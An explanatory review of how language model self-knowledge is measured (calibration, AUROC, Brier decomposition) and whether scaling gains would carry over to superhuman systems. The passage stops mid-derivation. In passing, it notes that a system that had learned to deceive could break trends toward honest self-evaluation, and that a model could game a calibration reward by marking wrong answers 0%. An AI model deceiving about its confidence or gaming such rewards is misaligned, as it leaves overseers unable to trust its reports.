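# Extrapolating Language Model Self-Knowledge to Frontier and Superhuman Systems

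## What self-knowledge means and how it is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. They answer questions on almost any subject, but their wrong answers read as fluently as their right ones, so readers often cannot tell them apart. Researchers use "self-knowledge" to mean a model's ability to tell what it knows, which of its answers are right, and which tasks it can do. The term implies nothing about consciousness. To measure self-knowledge, researchers ask a model many questions with known answers, collect its confidence in each answer, and compare that confidence with whether the answer was right.

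*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) treats self-knowledge as one part of honesty, since a system cannot report its confidence faithfully unless it can recognise what it does and does not know. This ability matters more as systems improve, because people can look up the answer to a trivia question but may have no way to check an answer in a field where the model outperforms them. Several proposals for keeping such systems safe depend on the model reporting what it knows, or on researchers extracting that knowledge from its internals.

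The measures are older than language models. Weather forecasters wanted to know whether it rained on 80% of the days when they forecast an 80% chance of rain, and psychologists wanted to know whether people are right more often when they feel sure. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) reviews the methods psychologists use.

### Calibration

Confidence here means a number between 0 and 1, or 0% and 100%, that a model attaches to an answer. Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency: of the answers with 80% confidence, 80% are right. Write $p$ for the confidence and $c$ for correctness, with $c = 1$ for a right answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value of $p$ that it uses,

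$$\Pr(c = 1 \mid p) = p.$$

Calibration is a property of a set of answers. A single answer given at 80% confidence is either right or wrong, and neither outcome shows whether the confidence should have been 80%.

The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into $M$ bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

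$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of answers, $\mathrm{acc}_m$ is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ is the bin's average confidence. A score of zero is perfect. The absolute value does not show the direction of the error, so *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a signed gap, average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one.

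Calibration results depend on how the predictions are binned. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted the same rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with nine, ten and eleven bins and got three very different plots. Research groups also bin predictions differently, which makes ECEs hard to compare between papers. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions in each, while ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten bins of equal width.

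### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its overall level. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the extreme case of someone who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. This person has perfect discrimination, because every right answer gets higher confidence than every wrong one, but terrible calibration.

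The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of right answers with confidence above a cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it, as the cut-off moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones. AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so halving every confidence value doesn't change it.

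*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) compares two hypothetical models to show how much calibration and discrimination can diverge. In a slightly simplified version, both models answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Model A gives 80% confidence every time. Model B gives 95% on each right answer and 60% on each wrong one.

Model A gives every answer 80% confidence and gets 80% of them right, so its ECE is 0. All 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied in confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5. Model B gives 95% confidence to 80 answers, all right, and 60% confidence to 20 answers, all wrong. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.60, so its ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16. Its AUROC is 1 because every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

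So B is the worse model by the usual calibration measure. But for someone with time to double-check only twenty of the answers, B identifies exactly the right twenty, while A gives no help in choosing them.

B's fault is also much easier to fix. An engineer could use questions with known answers to work out that B's 95% means 100% and its 60% means 0%. Reading B's scores this way would remove the calibration error for as long as the pattern held on new questions. Relabelling can't help A, because A gives every answer the same confidence.

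### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - c_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. Model A scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 and Model B scores 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.074, so B does better on this measure. Calculating the score doesn't require bins.

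It is also a proper score, meaning that nobody can expect to do better by reporting something other than their real estimate. If the true chance of being right is $q$ and the report is $p$, the expected score is $(p - q)^2 + q(1 - q)$, which is smallest when $p = q$.

In 1973 Allan Murphy showed that the score splits into three terms, which Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out as

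$$\mathrm{Brier} = \mathrm{reliability} - \mathrm{resolution} + \mathrm{uncertainty}.$$

Suppose a model uses a handful of confidence levels $p_k$, with $n_k$ answers at each, of which a share $a_k$ is right, and let $a$ be its overall accuracy. Then

$$\mathrm{reliability} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k - a_k)^2, \qquad \mathrm{resolution} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k - a)^2, \qquad \mathrm{uncertainty} = a(1 - a).$$

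Despite its name, reliability measures miscalibration, so zero is best. Resolution measures how much the share of right answers varies between confidence levels, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 80% | 88% |
| Signed gap | 0 | +0.08 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.16 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.074 |
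| Resolution | 0 | 0.16 |
| Uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.074 |

According to Siegert, a forecast is useful when its resolution exceeds its reliability term, because it then scores better than a constant forecast of the average rate. Miscalibration at a single probability level can be enough to lose that advantage. Siegert constructs a forecaster that is exactly right at five of six equally common probability levels but gives 100% whenever the true chance is 55%. Its reliability term is about 0.034 and its resolution is about 0.029, so it scores worse than the constant forecast.

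Resolution is similar to discrimination, but it ignores whether higher confidence goes with right or wrong answers. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) includes the extreme case of a model with 0% confidence in every right answer and 100% in every wrong one. Its resolution is as high as B's, but its AUROC is 0 and its Brier score is 1, the worst possible. The split of the Brier score into three terms is exact only when a model uses a limited set of confidence levels. For continuous values, researchers have to go back to bins, and the terms may then not add up to the score.

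The uncertainty term makes Brier scores hard to compare between models of different ability. A model that is right 95 times in 100 and always gives 95% confidence has a Brier score of 0.0475. That is better than Model B's score, although the model's confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC has a related weakness. Servajean and Servajean explain that skill at a task limits how much information is available for judging one's answers. A fair comparison therefore needs accuracy control, which means first equalising the models' shares of right and wrong answers.

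### Error detection

Error detection is identifying which of a set of given answers are wrong, including the model's own answers. Unlike discrimination, it requires choosing a cut-off, because each answer must be either flagged or left alone.

Suppose a firm re-checks every answer with confidence below 50%. Model B's wrong answers all have 60% confidence, so this rule catches none of them. Any cut-off between 60% and 95% would catch all twenty and flag no correct answers. If a model discriminates well, a good cut-off exists, but finding it requires either calibration or past answers that have already been graded. With Model A, every cut-off flags either all hundred answers or none.

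A researcher can show a model a question with a proposed answer, either the model's own or from another source, and measure P(True), the probability the model gives that the answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues expected a model's own answers to be harder for it to judge, because it had already found them plausible, whereas someone else's mistakes may be easier to spot. They also point out that a language model normally has no explicit way to tell whether it wrote a given text.

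### Before an attempt and after it

A model can state its confidence before or after it answers a question. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) argue in *CALIBER* that these are estimates of two different quantities. Confidence stated beforehand is based only on the question, and should equal the model's success rate over all the attempts it might make. Confidence stated afterwards can also draw on the model's reasoning and answer, and should equal the probability that this particular answer is correct.

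If a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, its ideal confidence before each attempt is 60%. After each attempt, the ideal is 100% if the attempt succeeded and 0% if it failed. A model that still gave 60% after every attempt would be perfectly calibrated on this problem, but its confidence would not help decide which attempts to believe.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability a model gives, before answering, that it will answer correctly. A high P(IK) does not always mean the model has knowledge in the ordinary sense. For example, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would succeed about three times in four by picking at random. Kadavath and colleagues credit this example to Owain Evans.

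A model's confidence before it attempts a question can help decide whether to pass the question to a stronger system or a person, and estimating it takes little compute because the model doesn't have to produce an answer. Its confidence afterwards can help decide whether to act on the answer. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) takes this distinction from research on human memory, where psychologists study the "feeling of knowing" that comes before a person retrieves a fact. For the earlier estimate, Kale instructs the model not to solve the problem. For the later one, he shows the model its own answer and asks for the probability that it is correct.

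### Stated confidence and internal probabilities

Stated confidence is the confidence a model writes out, either as a number such as "85%" or as a phrase from a list. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives the model ten phrases to choose from, ranging from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a ten-point range. Anyone with access to a chatbot can collect stated confidence.

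At each step of writing, a model assigns an internal probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Researchers who can see these probabilities may ask the model whether a proposed answer is true or false and read the probability of the token for "true", or they may average the log-probabilities of the tokens in the answer itself. Many companies do not show these probabilities to outside users of their models, which is one reason so many studies rely on stated confidence.

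Neither the probability a model assigns to its words nor the confidence it states directly gives the chance that its answer is right. A model that is certain who the first American president was still has to divide its probability between "Washington" and longer ways of naming him, so the probability of any one wording can be lower than the model's confidence in the answer. Cacioli describes the average log-probability as a measure of fluency, which depends on both the quality of the answer and the model's habits of phrasing. A model produces a stated confidence such as "85%" by the same process as the answer, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues warn that this figure may partly reflect the wording of the prompt or the model's readiness to follow instructions.

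A model's internal computations can separate its right answers from its wrong ones even when its written confidence does not. In that case, the model has latent knowledge, which is information it holds but does not necessarily report.

### Knowing one's limits and knowing what is hard

Suppose a quiz has 80 easy questions and 20 obscure ones, and a model, like most other models, gets the easy ones right and the obscure ones wrong. If it assigns 95% confidence to questions that look familiar and 60% to those that look obscure, it reproduces Model B's results exactly, including the AUROC of 1, without using any information about itself. Kadavath and colleagues raise this concern about their own work. A model that seems to estimate whether it knows the answer may instead be estimating how hard the question is in general.

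*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes difficulty from confidence. It defines a question's difficulty as the share of a reference group of models, excluding the one under study, that get it wrong. Confidence is specific to one model and one response. The two usually go together, but a model may be confident on a question that most others get wrong, or unsure on one that most others get right. Difficulty in this sense also depends on which models are in the group, so it is a rough measure.

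Tests of self-knowledge have to rule out predictions based only on a question's general difficulty. In one design, Kadavath and colleagues take two models of equal size trained on different text and keep only the questions that one gets right and the other wrong. If P(IK) reflects self-knowledge, each model should give higher values to the questions it gets right. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares only pairs of questions that equal numbers of other models solved. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) studies predictions of behaviour and applies a stricter test, in which a model's prediction about itself must add something to what the behaviour of other models already predicts. Even passing that test would not prove self-knowledge, because the model might simply interpret the questions better than the comparison models do.

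This difference matters for forecasts about future systems. A model's training text contains a lot of evidence about what people find difficult, but it can contain very little about the model's own limits, because the model did not exist when people wrote the text.

### Three stages of training

Developers build a modern language model in stages, and each stage rewards something different.

A base model has completed only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. For each token in the training text, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. Like the Brier score, this logarithmic score is proper, so the training favours probabilities that match real frequencies. But these are frequencies in human writing, so if people often repeat a mistake, a well-calibrated predictor of text gives the mistake a high probability.

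Post-training is further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers typically show the model examples of good replies and then have people rate its own replies. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, shifts the model towards replies that get high ratings. This stage does not directly reward confidence that matches how often the model is right, and the model's probabilities become tendencies to act in particular ways rather than forecasts of what a human writer would put next.

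Reasoning training is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics and coding. The model writes out long chains of reasoning and makes several attempts at each problem. An attempt earns a reward if its final answer passes the check, and training raises the probability of attempts that do better than the others on the same problem. Without a reward for calibration, a right answer earns the same whether the model gave it 51% confidence or 99%. Developers can add such a reward, for example the negative of the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result. Finlay and colleagues explain that developers also have to keep the reward for right answers, because a model could otherwise score very well by giving wrong answers and marking them 0%.

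## Gains with model size and the argument built on them

The idea that larger language models judge their own answers better comes mainly from 2022 experiments by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They used four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. All four had the same kind of training, so size was the main difference between them. Smaller models did too poorly on the tasks to be worth including.

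### Calibration on multiple-choice questions

Kadavath and colleagues first gave the models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and measured the probability they assigned to each letter. Many of the questions came from BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 varied tasks. The larger models had lower expected calibration error in almost every case, and a few solved examples in the prompt lowered it further. Calibration was worse when a model had to write out its chosen option in full instead of giving its letter.

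A model can do well on multiple-choice questions by comparing the options with one another. It has to rate George Washington a more plausible first president than Michael Jackson, but it doesn't have to judge whether any option is correct. To test whether models can make that judgment, the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply on MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, and calibration became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and showing it twenty solved examples didn't fix this.

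Asking for P(True) on one proposed answer at a time worked better. Half of the proposed answers were correct and half were wrong options picked at random. The largest model was well calibrated here, except that it was overconfident when its probabilities were near 0% or 100%.

### Judging their own answers

The wrong options in that test came from the people who wrote the questions. The researchers then applied the same format to answers that the models had written themselves. They used five kinds of task:

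- trivia questions from TriviaQA
- LAMBADA, where the model supplies a missing word in a passage
- arithmetic
- GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems
- HumanEval, where the model writes short Python programs that a computer then tests

Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) values were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%, although the largest model already gave noticeably higher values to its right answers than to its wrong ones. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC.

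Models also judged their answers better when they could see several of their own attempts. The researchers sampled five answers to a question from the model, showed it all five, and asked whether a particular one was right. For example, a model asked for the third American president might answer Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and then be asked about "James Monroe". Seeing the alternatives helped a lot on tasks with short answers, but less on GSM8K and HumanEval, where each attempt is a worked solution or a program.

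The result people most often extrapolate compares a model's accuracy on all the answers it wrote with its accuracy on only those to which it gave a P(True) above 50%. Accuracy was substantially higher on the second group, and the gap grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues took this to mean that the models' ability to check answers was improving faster than their ability to produce them, which fits the common intuition that checking a solution is easier than finding one.

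Larger models' answers are also harder to check, because better models make subtler mistakes. The researchers measured this by having models of each size judge answers from models of every other size. Every model found small models' answers easier to sort into right and wrong, and larger models were better judges of any given set of answers. When models judged their own answers, the improvement in judgement outweighed the added difficulty over the range of sizes tested. The experiment does not guarantee that this would hold at larger sizes.

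One measure, the Brier score for P(True), did not show the expected steady improvement with model size on arithmetic, GSM8K and HumanEval. The small models got almost everything wrong on these tasks, so they could get an excellent score by giving every answer a P(True) near zero.

### Training a model to predict its own success

Kadavath and colleagues had to train the models further to obtain P(IK), the probability, estimated before answering, that the model knows the answer. They added an output to each model and drew 30 answers to every training question. If 20 of the 30 were right, the question appeared in the training data 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". The training penalty was the logarithmic score, which in this case is smallest when the model predicts 67%, so the added output learned to estimate the model's success rate.

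The 52-billion-parameter model learned this well for trivia. The researchers then tested whether a model trained to do this only on trivia could predict its success on other tasks. The table gives the AUROC of P(IK) for that model and for a version also trained on arithmetic, LAMBADA and writing Python functions. Neither version was trained on GSM8K.

| Test task | Practice on trivia only | Practice on four tasks |
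|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The trivia-only model's AUROC on LAMBADA and GSM8K was not far above chance (0.5). Calibration transferred worse than discrimination. On LAMBADA, that model gave low probabilities to nearly every question and had a Brier score of 0.431, when a constant answer of 50% would have scored 0.25. Broader training raised the AUROC on GSM8K but shifted the model from mostly underconfident to overconfident on that task. Transfer generally improved with model size on the three tasks where the researchers compared sizes. They ran GSM8K only on the largest model because it was too hard for the smaller ones.

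P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, although the models' training had included only questions without such information. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the largest model put its chance of answering correctly at 18%. With a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the figure rose to 78%. On maths problems, correct hints raised P(IK), while misleading hints partly fooled the model but raised P(IK) less.

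The test meant to separate self-knowledge from a sense of general difficulty compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. Model A gave an average P(IK) of 46% to the questions that only it could answer and 41% to those that only Model B could. Model B averaged 48% on its own questions and 41% on A's. So the models did have some information about themselves, but it moved their predictions by only about six percentage points. In a second check, B learned to predict B's successes better than A did (AUROC 0.872 against 0.846), but the two models learned to predict A's successes equally well.

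### Finding an error and explaining it

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models to summarise some aspect of a text, judge whether a summary had a flaw, and write a critique describing the flaw. In one example, a model summarised a story as taking place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique correctly identified the setting as a video game.

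The model's critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. When a human writer had planted a flaw, readers found it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them.

Larger models also wrote more helpful critiques of their own work, even though that work was harder to criticise. The share of summaries in which readers found nothing to criticise rose from under 15% for the weakest model to over 30% for the best. As in the Anthropic experiments, the models' ability to find mistakes grew faster than the mistakes became harder to find. The pattern was less clear on four artificial tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, where a program could check every critique.

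Saunders and colleagues were cautious about extending the trend. Their five models were trained on different data, so the researchers ordered them by prediction error on the training tasks instead of by parameter count. They saw "no strong reason" to think the improvement was a fundamental trend, and did not know whether it would hold after reinforcement learning.

The researchers also compared how well a model detects a flaw with how well it explains one. For detection, the model wrote two answers to the same question, and the researchers kept the one it rated less likely to be flawed. For explanation, they kept the answer whose critique people judged less damaging. Because both answers were to the same question, a model could not do well by recognising which questions are hard. Both methods chose better answers than random selection would on every task the models could do at all, and the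 advantage from detection may have grown slightly with scale.

On summaries, models were better at detecting mistakes than at explaining them, by about the same margin at every scale. Larger models therefore appeared to have information about their mistakes that they did not state. The same was true of a logic task, but on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions, critiques did better than detection. Saunders and colleagues also give a less interesting reason for the gap on summaries. A model might recognise a particular writer's style and guess that this writer makes more mistakes, without noticing any.

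### Commercial models in 2026

In July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues measured the stated confidence of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions that they wrote and kept private. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular Madrid kiosk on a particular day. Each model answered the whole set three times.

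Each question had four options, so a model that guessed at random and always gave 25% confidence would have an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. A single human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105.

The larger model of a generation generally did better. The table pairs models from the same generation, larger model first. In the third pair, the larger model was released slightly later.

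| Larger and smaller model | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | 0.103, 0.145 | 0.069, 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 | 0.149, 0.183 | 0.141, 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 0.191, 0.251 | 0.124, 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Flash-Lite | 0.103, 0.367 | 0.086, 0.344 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash | 0.213, 0.227 | 0.198, 0.188 |
| GPT-5 Standard, GPT-5 Mini | 0.117, 0.131 | 0.067, 0.091 |

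The larger model has the better Brier score in all six pairs, but the smaller one has the better ECE, which measures only calibration, in two of them. For Gemini 2.5, the difference in ECE is about as large as the variation between runs, but for Claude 4.5 it is well above that variation. The larger model was also more accurate in every pair, which may explain part of its advantage in Brier score.

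GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting is an exception to the pattern. It scored 0.141, slightly worse than the smaller GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, although the differences are within the variation between runs. Refusals also make the comparison less clear. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, which hurt a model's score much less than a confident wrong answer. Nano refused 18.7% of the time. Many of the recorded refusals were on copyright grounds, in response to questions about the text of books.

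Newer models did not always do better than older ones. Each new Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet in the set improved on the one before, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models in the test, had the worst score at 0.367, behind both Gemini 2.5 models. Nearly all its stated confidences were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and its high-confidence answers were often wrong.

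### The extrapolation argument

A superhuman system is one whose answers in some field are better than those of the people who would check them. The extrapolation argument starts from past gains with size and concludes that future systems, including superhuman ones, will have reliable self-knowledge that people can use. It needs five premises:

1. The gains continue beyond the sizes that researchers have tested.
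2. They are gains in self-knowledge, and not only in accuracy.
3. They survive post-training and reasoning training.
4. They hold on harder tasks, including tasks whose answers nobody can check.
5. What a model knows about itself either appears in its reports or can be read from its internals.

Kadavath and colleagues did not make this argument. They called their results encouraging, but the limits they listed cover much of the same ground as the premises. Their main experiments used base models, and they expected models with further training to be less well calibrated. In a brief test on models trained with human feedback, calibration was poor until they adjusted the models' probabilities. They also noted that learning to predict text teaches a model to imitate people, so their experiments could not distinguish "the truth" from "what humans say". That distinction matters once a system knows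 something people don't. Finally, they noted that a system that had learned to deceive could break any simple trend towards honest self-evaluation.

The conclusion needs all five premises, so strong evidence for one is not enough, and moderate doubts about each add up. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The premises are probably not independent, because a discovery that undermined one could well undermine others.

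### Do the gains continue beyond the tested sizes?

The gains from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, a 65-fold range, were fairly consistent across tasks, which supports premise 1. It would be surprising if they stopped exactly at the largest size tested. It is harder to tell how far they continue, because four model sizes provide little evidence about that.

In an invented example, four models' confidence has AUROCs of 0.66, 0.72, 0.77 and 0.81, and each model is four times as large as the one before. The table shows three curves fitted to these values and extended through three more fourfold increases in size, to about 3.3 trillion parameters.

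| | 0.8B | 3B | 12B | 52B | 3.3T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scores | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.81 | |
| Same gain at every step | 0.665 | 0.715 | 0.765 | 0.815 | 0.965 |
| Distance to 1 shrinks by 18% per step | 0.660 | 0.720 | 0.769 | 0.810 | 0.894 |
| Levels off at 0.90 | 0.660 | 0.727 | 0.775 | 0.810 | 0.866 |

Every curve passes within 0.01 of every score, a smaller gap than most experiments of this kind could measure, but the forecasts differ a lot. A wrong answer gets higher confidence than a right one in about 3 or 4 of every 100 pairs at an AUROC of 0.965, and in about 13 at an AUROC of 0.866.

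The linear trend can't continue indefinitely, because one more step would take AUROC above its maximum of 1. The Brier score and ECE can't fall below zero. Gains on all three must slow eventually, but we can't tell from past gains whether they will slow near a perfect score or well short of it.

The choice of measure can also change the shape of a trend. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, examined claims that some abilities are missing in small models and appear suddenly in large ones. Their explanation begins with a model whose prediction error falls smoothly as its number of parameters $N$ grows. For some constants $c$ and $\alpha < 0$, the chance of getting one token right is

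$$p(N) = e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}},$$

which rises smoothly with $N$. If a task counts as solved only when all $L$ tokens of the answer are right, and the tokens are treated as independent, accuracy is roughly $p(N)^L$. For a five-token answer, an increase in $p$ from 50% to 70% to 90% raises accuracy from 3% to 17% to 59%. The underlying improvement is steady, but the graph of accuracy looks as if the ability appeared from almost nothing.

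Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the sudden gains that an earlier researcher had listed on BIG-Bench appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. When they rescored Google's LaMDA models on the same tasks with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. They also attributed sudden gains to small test sets, which can make a weak model look as if it has no ability, and to gaps between the model sizes tested. The GPT-3 models in their own study came in four sizes, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next.

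This matters for the best-known result about self-knowledge, because accuracy among answers with a P(True) above 50% depends on a cut-off. Suppose a model gives 48% to all its right answers and 40% to all its wrong ones. No answer passes the cut-off, so the measure shows no self-knowledge. If a slightly larger model gives 52% and 44%, every right answer passes and every wrong one fails, so the measure shows perfect self-knowledge, even though AUROC is 1 for both models. Many of the P(True) values that Kadavath and colleagues recorded without solved examples were close to 50%, where small shifts like this matter most. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous measures for forecasting how models will change with size, and that advice applies here too.

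Continuous measures don't rule out real jumps, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that they do. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested their explanation on models saved at different points during training. On two sets of exam questions, accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all began to improve once prediction error fell below a certain level. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. Self-knowledge could therefore improve or worsen abruptly at some larger size, even if results from smaller models gave no sign of it.

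Kadavath and colleagues found that one signal of whether a model knows an answer became less useful on HumanEval as the models grew. They drew 200 answers to each question and measured how much the answers varied, on the theory that a model which knows the answer will keep repeating it. But the larger models could solve the same programming problem in many different ways, so varied answers no longer meant that a model didn't know how to solve it. The signal had depended on smaller models lacking this ability.

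In practice, outsiders can no longer easily study model size, because companies generally don't publish the parameter counts of their leading commercial models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues list their 15 models by name and maker only, so "larger" there refers to a model's place in a company's range. An outsider can see that Claude Opus 4.6 did better than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but can't plot either score against size.

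Progress also comes partly from what happens after a model has learned to predict text, and scores can change without a change in size. Three of the entries from ffrench-Constant and colleagues are the same GPT-5 model with different limits on how much it reasons before answering. It scored 0.141 at the low setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one. The gap between the low and standard settings is larger than the gap between GPT-5 Standard and the smaller GPT-5 Mini, although variation between runs could explain much of either gap.

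Results from open models, whose sizes are public, show that self-knowledge depends on much besides size. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, measured P(True) on five open models with up to about eight billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions, AUROC was 0.363 for a 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, 0.548 for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen and 0.667 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen. It was 0.494, no better than chance, for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained on a reasoning model's output. Rewording the prompt to ask the smaller Qwen to audit an answer raised its AUROC to 0.620, an increase of more than half the difference between the two Qwen models under the original wording.

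Phalod's study is small, with one author and two sets of multiple-choice questions, and it can't show what happens in models hundreds of times larger. But its two Qwen models, which come from the same family, improved with size, as the Anthropic models did. The DeepSeek model, which was trained differently, did not fit this pattern. Premise 1 therefore has the most support when developers enlarge a model without changing its training. Kadavath and colleagues tested that case in 2022, but developers now also improve models in other ways.

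## How much of the gain is only higher accuracy

Premise 2 of the extrapolation argument is that the gains with size are in self-knowledge, not only in accuracy. Larger models usually get more questions right, which can improve their calibration scores even if they judge their own answers no better.

### A model that always gives 95%

Take a model that attaches 95% confidence to every answer, whatever the question.

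| Share of answers right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| 10%, on a harder test | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.5 |

If a model always reports 95% confidence, its calibration error falls from 0.40 to 0.05 as its accuracy rises from 55% to 90%. Its confidence never distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, even though a graph of calibration error against model size would seem to show fast progress in self-knowledge. On a test where the same model gets 10% right, its calibration error is 0.85.

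Extending the falling line for calibration error means forecasting accuracy, because the line keeps falling only while models improve faster than their tasks get harder. Calibration error stays at 0.40 if each new model gets tasks just hard enough to hold its accuracy at 55%, and it rises if the tasks are harder than that. People tend to give better models harder work, so a forecast based on a fixed set of test questions may underestimate calibration error in actual use.

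Some real models come very close to this example. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The two tests were ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, and TruthfulQA. The table shows the results for Google's Gemma 3 models.

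| Gemma 3 model | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.516 | 23.7% | 0.675 | 0.489 |
| 4B | 72.6% | 0.224 | 0.544 | 41.2% | 0.541 | 0.527 |
| 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 | 67.1% | 0.262 | 0.640 |

On ARC-Challenge, calibration error fell by a factor of ten while AUROC stayed near chance. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, and that sum is between 0.94 and 0.96 for all three models. So they behaved almost exactly like the imaginary model. The 12-billion-parameter model had nearly four times as much calibration error on TruthfulQA as on ARC-Challenge, because it got fewer TruthfulQA answers right.

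The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for all eleven models on both tests. Shen concludes that calibration improved with size because accuracy rose towards a fixed level of confidence, not because larger models became more cautious. His models are small, so the results don't settle what happens at the sizes of leading commercial systems, but they do show that a smooth improvement in calibration over a 28-fold range of sizes can come almost entirely from higher accuracy.

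### How much accuracy alone can explain

Most models vary their confidence at least a little. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, work out a more general case, in which two models have the same spread of confidence over their right answers and the same spread over their wrong answers, and differ only in their accuracy $a$. Write $r$ for the average confidence on right answers and $w$ for the average on wrong ones. If the models are overconfident in every bin, ECE is average confidence minus accuracy:

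$$\mathrm{ECE} = a r + (1-a)w - a = w - a(1 - r + w).$$

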